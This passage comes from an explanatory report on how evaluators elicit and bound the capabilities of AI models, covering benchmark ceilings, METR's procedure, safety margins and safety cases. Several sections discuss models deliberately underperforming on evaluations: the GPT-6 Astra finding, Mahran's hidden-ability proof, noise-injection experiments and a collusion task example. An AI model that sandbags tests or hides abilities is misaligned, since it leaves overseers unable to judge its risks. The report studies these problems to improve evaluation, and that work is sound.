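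Scores can also stop rising because a benchmark has no harder tasks left. The longest tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber tasks take a skilled person about 12 hours. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on them almost every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so it could not tell how quickly the two models' reliability would fall on longer tasks. Better elicitation could hardly have raised those scores. Faulty graders that reject correct answers can also lower the highest possible score. If 8 of 100 tasks have such graders, no honest method will score above 92%, and an evaluator might mistake that plateau for the limit of the model's ability.

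When a benchmark saturates, evaluators usually turn to a harder one, which takes time to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of easy tasks contain enough information to make a harder benchmark unnecessary. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and counted a task as easy if the three best models of one half-year all solved it. They then tried to predict how well the next half-year's models would do on the harder tasks, using only transcripts in which those models had solved easy ones. In the best method, a language model compared transcripts from two models and judged which showed more ability. This method's average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average old one.

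The method was much less reliable in some periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten tests, and it underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The experiment also compared different models rather than different ways of eliciting the same one. Still, an evaluator could use the idea as a warning sign. If a new scaffold leaves a model's score at 98% but clearly improves its solutions, the score has probably stopped rising because the benchmark can't measure further improvement.

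### A second team, or the same team later

Evaluators who think they have reached a plateau can ask another team to beat their score. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one. METR's trials of Claude Code and Codex were an informal version of this check, since engineers at other companies had built those scaffolds.

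A second team's failure to raise a score is good evidence that the estimate has stopped rising only if that team brings different ideas. Two groups that read the same papers and use the same software will tend to miss the same things. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran their own private cyber tasks, and both found that larger budgets raised scores. Their agreement makes it less likely that the effect came from one team's tasks. It doesn't show that either team had found the highest score its models could reach, especially since both used similar techniques to help the models keep track of long attempts.

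An evaluator can also use two teams' results to estimate roughly how many solvable tasks both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from two catches. Suppose the first team gets a model to solve 40 tasks and the second gets it to solve 36, with 30 in common. The second team has found three quarters of the first team's 40. If it has also found three quarters of all the tasks the model can solve, there are 36 / 0.75 = 48 such tasks. The teams have found 46 between them, so about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams share methods, or if some tasks are easier than others for everyone, because either one makes the overlap larger.

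Retesting a model after some months lets evaluators use techniques that did not exist during the first test. METR recommends comparing these later results with the original forecast. The results can be very surprising. Naptime appeared only two months after the scores it overturned, and according to a summary of *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes brought out a model's hidden capabilities long after its release.

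Retests would show an evaluator how far past estimates fell short. If the best new methods had raised ten old estimates by 2 to 6 points within a year, the evaluator could reasonably guess a similar gain for the eleventh. This guess assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and the experiments on token budgets show how that assumption can fail. Results from models released before November 2025 would have suggested that small budgets were enough for cyber tasks, but they were not enough for later models.

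A retest also comes too late to inform the original decision. A developer that still controls the weights can respond to a worrying result by restricting access or adding safeguards, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

If scores follow a regular curve, evaluators can use low-effort tests to predict the result of a high-effort one. This may be possible for cyber tasks, where AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the same kind of rise, with no plateau, for seven models on two simulated networks.

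However, curves that agree over a short range can predict different scores beyond it. Suppose a model scores 20% at 1 million tokens and 30% at 10 million. A straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 40% at 100 million. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 35% passes through the same two points but predicts about 34%. A third measurement would help an evaluator choose between them.

Evaluators can test their extrapolation by holding back the results from the largest token budgets. For example, they can fit the curve to runs of up to 10 million tokens, predict the score at 50 million, and compare the prediction with a few real runs. If the predictions are accurate for several models, evaluators have some reason to trust the method for another model of the same kind at similar budgets. AISI still lists it as an open question whether results from small budgets can be used to predict results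 from large ones, and it is developing methods for this. It expects compute to help most on tasks where agents can check their own work, such as coding, so a curve fitted to cyber tasks may not apply to medical advice.

A comment on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* starts from tasks whose results a program can check. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily on these tasks, and the commenter expects this training to bring out most of a model's ability on them. The commenter proposes that evaluators conservatively assume better elicitation would make the model equally good at messier work. If a model manages eight-hour programming tasks but only one-hour tasks in an ordinary office, evaluators would plan for it to manage eight-hour tasks in both.

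This gives a rough upper limit that is easy to apply, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that training brought out nearly all of the model's ability on the checkable tasks. The commenter expects this only when the model uses about as much compute in the test as it did in training, so the limit may be too low for someone who can use much more. The second is that the model is no better at messy tasks than at checkable ones. That seems plausible for office work, but there is little reason to expect a limit based on programming to hold for persuasion, for example.

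### METR's procedure for deciding when to stop

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators look at the scores and also read the failed attempts to work out why each one failed. In the invented example, if model A failed because its reasoning was confused and model B failed because it used the wrong answer format, the evaluators would have good reason to expect more from B.

The procedure starts with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and that can reason before acting and use a command line. The scaffold must also have some way of managing long tasks. Evaluators run the model on the development set and sort its failures into spurious ones, real ones and trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one task could do harm on another. For example, if a model gives up on each approach too quickly, telling it to persist may make it waste its budget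 on hopeless approaches.

METR lists several signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special knowledge could notice and correct it, a language model could be trained to recognise examples of it, and it recurs in the same direction. For example, a sentence in the prompt might correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are. If a model overestimates difficulty about as often as it underestimates it, the problem is more likely to be poor judgement, which METR counts as a real failure.

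Evaluators fix what they can on the development set, run the model again and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and addressed either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes. They then run the model on the test set, where they may still correct spurious failures but not real ones.

The second condition lets a team stop while its estimate is still rising. If each round of fixes exposes new failures, the next round might well raise the score again. A team that meets METR's rule has therefore made a reasonable effort, but its score may not have reached a plateau. That fits METR's aim of forecasting what moderate further work would achieve.

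The result also depends on how the evaluators handle trade-offs, which METR leaves up to them. Suppose a model passes 55 of 100 test tasks, and of its 45 failures, 10 are spurious, 15 are trade-offs and 20 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 65%. The evaluators may repair the trade-offs during the test, which could raise the score to 80%, or work on them beforehand and accept whatever failures remain, which leaves it at 65%. A reader therefore needs to know which option they chose.

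METR adds some checks for poor elicitation. A model's success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest, so a low success rate on easy tasks suggests that something in the set-up is limiting the model's performance. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills, such as following instructions, suggests the same problem. Very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes. Evaluators may use their judgement about which runs to exclude, but if the exclusions lower the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that the evaluators are gaming the evaluation.

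An outside reviewer can check much of this work. The evaluators record what happened in every failed test run and why, and the reviewer reads the transcript to see whether the explanation fits and whether the team tried to fix that type of failure in advance.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used this method for a full evaluation or tested its three categories experimentally. To test them, one team could sort a model's failures into the categories and another could spend several more weeks on elicitation. Researchers could then count how many failures in each category had disappeared. If many of the "real" failures proved easy to fix, the method's scores would be too low.

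### Can testing ever set an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't set upper bounds, both because there is no principled test for optimal elicitation and because a model can learn from what it reads during a task. Evaluators might find that a model lacks one of the skills needed for an attack, but it could pick up that skill from a manual or from its own mistakes. Testing each skill separately therefore doesn't put an upper bound on the model's ability to carry out the whole attack.

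*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) uses a mathematical result to make a stronger claim about models that don't cooperate. The paper describes each model or evaluator by the inputs it can tell apart. A model can respond differently to two inputs only if it can tell them apart, and even then it doesn't have to.

In one of Mahran's examples, the 20 possible inputs are worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer. If a model misreads 8 as 3, it gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and 8, and the judge will catch the mistake if it tests both. But a model that also reads the reasoning can ignore the reasoning when it replies, and its replies will then match those of a model that reads only answers. The judge can therefore find out that a model misses something the judge reads,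 but not how much the model reads beyond that.

The result about hidden ability follows from the same idea. Suppose a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker one can. The strong model then has enough information to work out the weaker one's reply to any prompt. If it always gives that reply, the two models produce identical outputs, so any test based only on outputs must give them the same score, however hard the questions are and however good the grader is. Mahran concludes that a safety case can't show from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability unless it assumes the model is cooperating.

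The proof is sound but covers less than this conclusion may suggest. It shows that a perfect imitation of the weaker model exists, but not that any real model could compute one or would have enough information about the weaker model to try. A single mistake in the imitation would make the two models distinguishable, although the evaluator would still have to recognize the difference as a sign of hidden ability. Mahran also assumes that a model's reply depends only on the current input, and measures what the model can tell apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

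The proof also requires the model to stay fixed. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so the proof doesn't contradict the experiments in which fine-tuning on a few demonstrations recovered a hidden skill. Adding random noise to the weights also changes the model. Mahran cites a 2025 experiment in which Tice and colleagues instructed models to underperform and then added noise. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill. Evaluators with access to the weights can therefore get evidence that those who see only outputs can't.

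Mahran's theory allows an upper bound for a cooperative model, defined as one that passes the test whenever it can tell the necessary inputs apart. If such a model fails, it can't tell them apart. But a model that always performs as well as it can needs no further elicitation, so evaluators who call a model cooperative are assuming what they are trying to establish. When an ordinary model that isn't hiding anything fails, someone may still find a better elicitation method, so the failure doesn't set an upper bound.

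### A bound against a particular attacker

Redwood Research thinks evaluators can set an upper bound if they say whose efforts it covers. They test the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as capable as the people who might misuse it. They also fix the conditions of use, including the model, its safeguards and the available elicitation methods, and repeat the test when these change. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who work alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists and are probably more skilled.

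The formula for untried methods gives a rough idea of how strong such a bound is. Suppose the 100 contractors work for one month, and five attackers try methods of the same quality at the same rate per person. The attackers' chance of finding something better than the contractors' best in that month is 5 / 105, or about 5%. If the contractors then stop and the attackers continue, the chance rises to 50% by the end of month 20, when the attackers have done as much work as the contractors did. If the contractors keep working, it stays at about 5%. The calculation is crude, but it shows why Redwood's bound needs repeated testing, since a single evaluation before release becomes less reliable every month.

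Redwood accepts that no test team can substitute for the machine learning research community. It argues that this may not matter if the attackers are less skilled than the community, since the test team can read the same published methods as the attackers. The developer must also keep the weights secure so that it can respond if a new method makes the model dangerous. If it publishes the weights, thousands of people can work on the model and nobody can withdraw it.

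The two sides partly agree about misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle outdo attackers by using fine-tuning and versions of the model without refusals. They doubt that evaluators achieve this in practice, especially against states, whose secret abilities are hard for a test team to match. Their general claim is correct for a bound on what anyone could ever do with a model. Redwood's bound is a judgement of probability that covers only named attackers under fixed conditions. This kind of bound is often more useful to a company deciding whether to offer a model through its own servers.

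The disagreement is harder to settle when the model might be the adversary, because developers can't compare a test team's skill and staffing with the model's. Redwood suggests that developers list the reasons a model might underperform and then argue that training has removed each one. A general reluctance to do harmful tasks would show up during training, where developers could correct it. Deliberate failure on a few important tests might not, so developers would need separate evidence that it is unlikely. Redwood lists three kinds: the model can't think of the strategy, its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and its performance drops as usual on harder problems.

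These arguments have become weaker for the strongest models. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform without detection when testers push it to, so developers can no longer assume that such models are unable to do this. Trends are also a poor guide when progress is uneven. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than its earlier trend predicted. If either had underperformed just enough to match the trend, its score would have looked normal.

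The remaining option is to fine-tune the model on the tested skill, which requires enough similar tasks. Redwood gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test half, the developer never trains the model on collusion. The model then does well on the training tasks and scores low on collusion, but an honest model that is bad at colluding would produce the same results. Adding more collusion tasks, including some in the training half, would help distinguish the two cases.

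## How should decisions allow for capability not yet seen?

Developers often have to decide whether to release a model while better elicitation might still raise its score. They can allow for this with a safety margin, by acting before the measured score reaches the level they consider dangerous. For example, if a model would be dangerous at 50% on some test, a developer might add safeguards at 40%. The margin has to cover any ability the evaluators missed, plus whatever new methods bring out before the next test.

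### Ways to set a safety margin

The simplest way to allow for unseen capability is to lower the pass mark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic did this in 2023. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold well before it was reliable, which makes sense when an attacker can keep trying.

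Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company dropped that number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the precise buffer a model needs. Anthropic replaced it with two looser requirements. Elicitation had to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, and staff had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

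A fixed number is easy for outsiders to check, but to choose one sensibly, a developer needs good evidence of how much elicitation tends to raise capability estimates.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers report improvements on hundreds of different tests, and five points on one may mean more than five points on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then they estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

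CEG = C′ / C.

In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second, fine-tuned copy picked the most promising one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion weights that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was more than 26.

When no such pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues interpolate. Another mathematics method, for example, added 8 points to the score, and 200 times more training compute had added 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the method's 8 points correspond to about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

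The table gives some of their estimates. The running cost is a multiple of what the model costs to use without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Tested on | CEG | Fine-tuning compute, as share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning prompts | many benchmarks | over 9 | none | 10× |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | 1× |
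| Picking the best of 100 solutions | mathematics | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200× |
| AlphaCode's selection methods | coding | about 6 | about 0.45% | under 2× |
| InstructGPT (training on human feedback) | following instructions | over 3,900 | about 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, so people who could not afford to train such a model could still improve one.

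Evaluators can convert a CEG into a safety margin. If scores on a test of dangerous capabilities rise by *b* points for each tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement with a CEG of *G* adds about *b* · log₁₀(*G*) points. With *b* = 10, a CEG of 5 adds about 7 points and a CEG of 20 adds about 13. A 10-point margin would cover the first enhancement but not the second.

The measure is unreliable when extra training barely raises a score, because even a modest improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. One straight-line estimate was 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high. The measure also means little for an agent that browses the web or runs code, since no amount of training would let a model do that without tools. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method looks best.

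A developer also cannot estimate the combined effect of several enhancements by multiplying their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, and their figures for AlphaCode, a programming system, show that the gains can be uneven. As its developers added six techniques one after another, the share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the six additions lowered the score, though two of those falls were small enough to be due to chance.

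### Newer estimates, and how long a margin lasts

The 2023 figures come from models that had little training in reasoning or tool use. Developers now train models in both, so asking a current model to think step by step helps much less than the table suggests. Other gains, such as those from long token budgets, have grown.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated the gain from that change in training. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for earlier OpenAI models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. The central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100 times. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. In the Claude models it examined, roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from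 letting the model reason for longer. Epoch AI was unsure which models were built on which, and called the estimates highly uncertain.

A margin also has to last until the next test, so the yearly rate of improvement matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal Anthropic estimate that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate the trend from published results but concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments.

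MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. Some of that drop came from better ways of training new models, which don't improve a model that already exists, so even 16 is probably too high here, though it can serve as a pessimistic case.

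The table shows the margin each rate implies, assuming again that scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Time until the next test | Margin at 3× a year | Margin at 16× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 6 months | 2.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 1 year | 4.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 3 years | 14.3 points | 36.1 points |

Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would have lasted about 20 months at the slower of these rates and about 8 months at the faster. The margins cover only future improvements, so a developer would have to add more for anything the first test missed. Progress also comes in jumps, as it did with Naptime, and a smooth yearly rate doesn't show them.

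### Elicitation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

The argument starts from a specific danger, for example that the model lets someone without technical skills find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators choose hacking exercises that stand in for this work and measure how apprentices score on them. If non-experts using the model score lower than apprentices, the developer concludes that the danger is absent and that non-experts probably can't use the model for harder attacks either.

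That conclusion fails if better elicitation would have raised the score. A developer can either put in enough elicitation to get close to the best score that the relevant attackers could reach, or stop earlier and extrapolate to allow for the rest. Goemans and colleagues mainly take the first approach and use cautious thresholds to cover the remaining gap.

They ask evaluators to refine the set-up much as METR advises, and to stop only when further work brings diminishing returns. They also ask that independent reviewers read the report and the transcripts, and that staff follow public leaderboards and developer forums to learn which methods work on similar models. Fine-tuning is meant to guard against deliberate underperformance as well as ordinary mistakes.

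Goemans and colleagues identify weak points in their own template. People who discover a better method may keep it secret. A state may hold a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than anything the evaluators have. Fine-tuning may fail if the demonstrations don't suit the model. Developers under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model is bad at. The template also assumes that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only reasons for a misleadingly low score.

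The template also treats each claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that attaching probabilities might be more accurate. If a case rests on six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%.

In the template, Goemans and colleagues (2024) considered it very unlikely that the models of the time could underperform on purpose. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that this is no longer a safe assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still bases its case about misaligned models partly on the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

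It is also getting harder to argue that the strongest models are safe because they lack dangerous skills. Once a developer accepts that a model has such a skill, as OpenAI did with Astra, the decision depends on whether the safeguards work. Elicitation still matters, because safeguards that are enough for a moderately skilled model may not be enough for a more skilled one.

### Three standards of effort

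The least demanding standard is to match the elicitation effort of a realistic attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough when the threat comes from unsophisticated people. This reduces the amount of testing needed, but it depends on judging the attacker's abilities correctly. Those abilities can change quickly, because an amateur can download a professional's scaffold as soon as someone publishes it.

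A stricter standard is to test with the best elicitation methods known at the time. Goemans and colleagues reserve it for sophisticated attackers, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it for dangerous-capability tests in general. This standard doesn't require guessing who the attacker is, but it covers only what people know how to do on the day of the test.

The most demanding standard is to allow for all foreseeable progress. Nobody can test with methods that don't exist yet, so this always requires extrapolation and a margin. The standard makes most sense for a model whose weights will be published or might be stolen, because people can keep improving it for years. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can use a lower standard and test again.

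The written rules mix these standards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under its July 2025 version, companies' elicitation should be at least state of the art and at least match that of the relevant attackers, and their safety margin should account for under-elicitation and later gains in capability. OpenAI tests with the best methods it has, while Google DeepMind tries to match a motivated attacker.

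Anthropic's current policy is less specific. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the latest on 2 December 2026, sets no standard for elicitation. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning in regular Risk Reports. This lets staff adopt new methods without rewriting the policy, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed rule for judging whether the company tested hard enough.

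### Weighing the two errors

A developer can release a dangerous model because its score was too low, or hold back a harmless one because the margin was too wide. Let *q* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test results. Let *D* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *W* the loss from withholding a harmless one. Withholding has the lower expected cost when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, which is the same as

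*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If the harm would be 99 times the loss, the developer should hold back a model that has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If quick detection and withdrawal would limit the harm to nine times the loss, the cut-off rises to 10%. The same test result can therefore justify offering a model through a company's servers but not publishing its weights.

Nobody knows *D* or *W* precisely, and different people bear them. The developer loses revenue when a release is delayed, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Goemans and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market, which is one reason to have outsiders review the decision.

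Withholding a model also postpones some of the benefits of AI. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

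Competition complicates the choice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument is weaker against a short delay to finish testing than against an open-ended pause, since a few weeks rarely change which developer leads.

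Developers usually have options between full release and none, such as offering a model to vetted users first, limiting how fast people can use it, or blocking certain requests. These steps reduce both the harm from a missed capability and the loss from a false alarm, so they are often better than widening the safety margin.

### Paying for long tests, and testing again

Long tests are cheap compared with a bad release, but they can still be expensive. AISI's cyber attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of its 71 short cyber tasks would cost around $7,100. If cost grows in proportion to tokens, attempts of 1 billion tokens would cost about $200 each, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $200,000. A large developer can easily pay that, but a small independent evaluator may not be able to.

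Staff time is often scarcer than money. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated post-training enhancements to six, because frequent testing under the shorter interval had left its teams less time to run more thorough tests and develop better methods.

More testing is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. A model that scores 5% against a threshold of 50% probably doesn't need another month of elicitation, unless the transcripts suggest that the set-up is limiting its score. A model that already exceeds the threshold needs safeguards whatever further testing finds. Evaluators learn the most from extra testing when a model scores just below the threshold.

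Retesting after release allows a narrower margin, as the table of time intervals shows. It can also catch improvements from newer models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the scaffolds got better as Opus spent more effort reasoning about them. An old model can therefore become more capable when a newer one comes out, even if no human engineer works on it again.

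Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, which gives it a regular chance to retest them. Davidson and colleagues say that a developer may need less of a buffer if it monitors how customers use a model and can stop risky enhancements. Goemans and colleagues want an emergency plan for taking the model offline, but warn that harm may come faster than anyone can respond. None of this helps once a model's weights are published, so the developer needs the whole buffer in place on the day of release.

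### Published studies with weak set-ups

Hospitals, courts and lawmakers mostly rely on published studies rather than running their own evaluations. Many of these studies test old models or give few details about the set-up. *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026 and revised in September, measured how common these problems are.

The audit used a language model to select, from 112,303 records of papers dated January 2022 to April 2026, 18,574 that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which is 150 for GPT-5.

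In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In 2025, 810 of 8,775 papers were still counted as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. These include papers that didn't specify which version of ChatGPT they used.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, and *Frontier Lag* assumed a delay of 180 days for the rest. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. The 746 papers with a known date and a scored model still lag behind, but by a median of 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

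The findings on elicitation don't depend on dates. Of 524 full papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them, and 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied. A missing detail doesn't prove that the set-up was weak, but without it readers can't judge how much higher the score might have been. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

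*Frontier Lag* illustrates how such choices can add up on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. It estimates that the score would fall to 9.9% after nine successive downgrades, including an older model, no tools and a poorer scaffold. The final figure is a rough illustration because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that test, and each of those three also changes the model.

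*Frontier Lag* found no significant difference in quality between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions about AI and those tested in papers with positive conclusions. It proposes a 13-item checklist on which researchers would report the exact model, the test date and the elicitation. The checklist would help a hospital see that a disappointing result came from an old model without tools, but someone would still have to rerun the study to find out what a current model can do.
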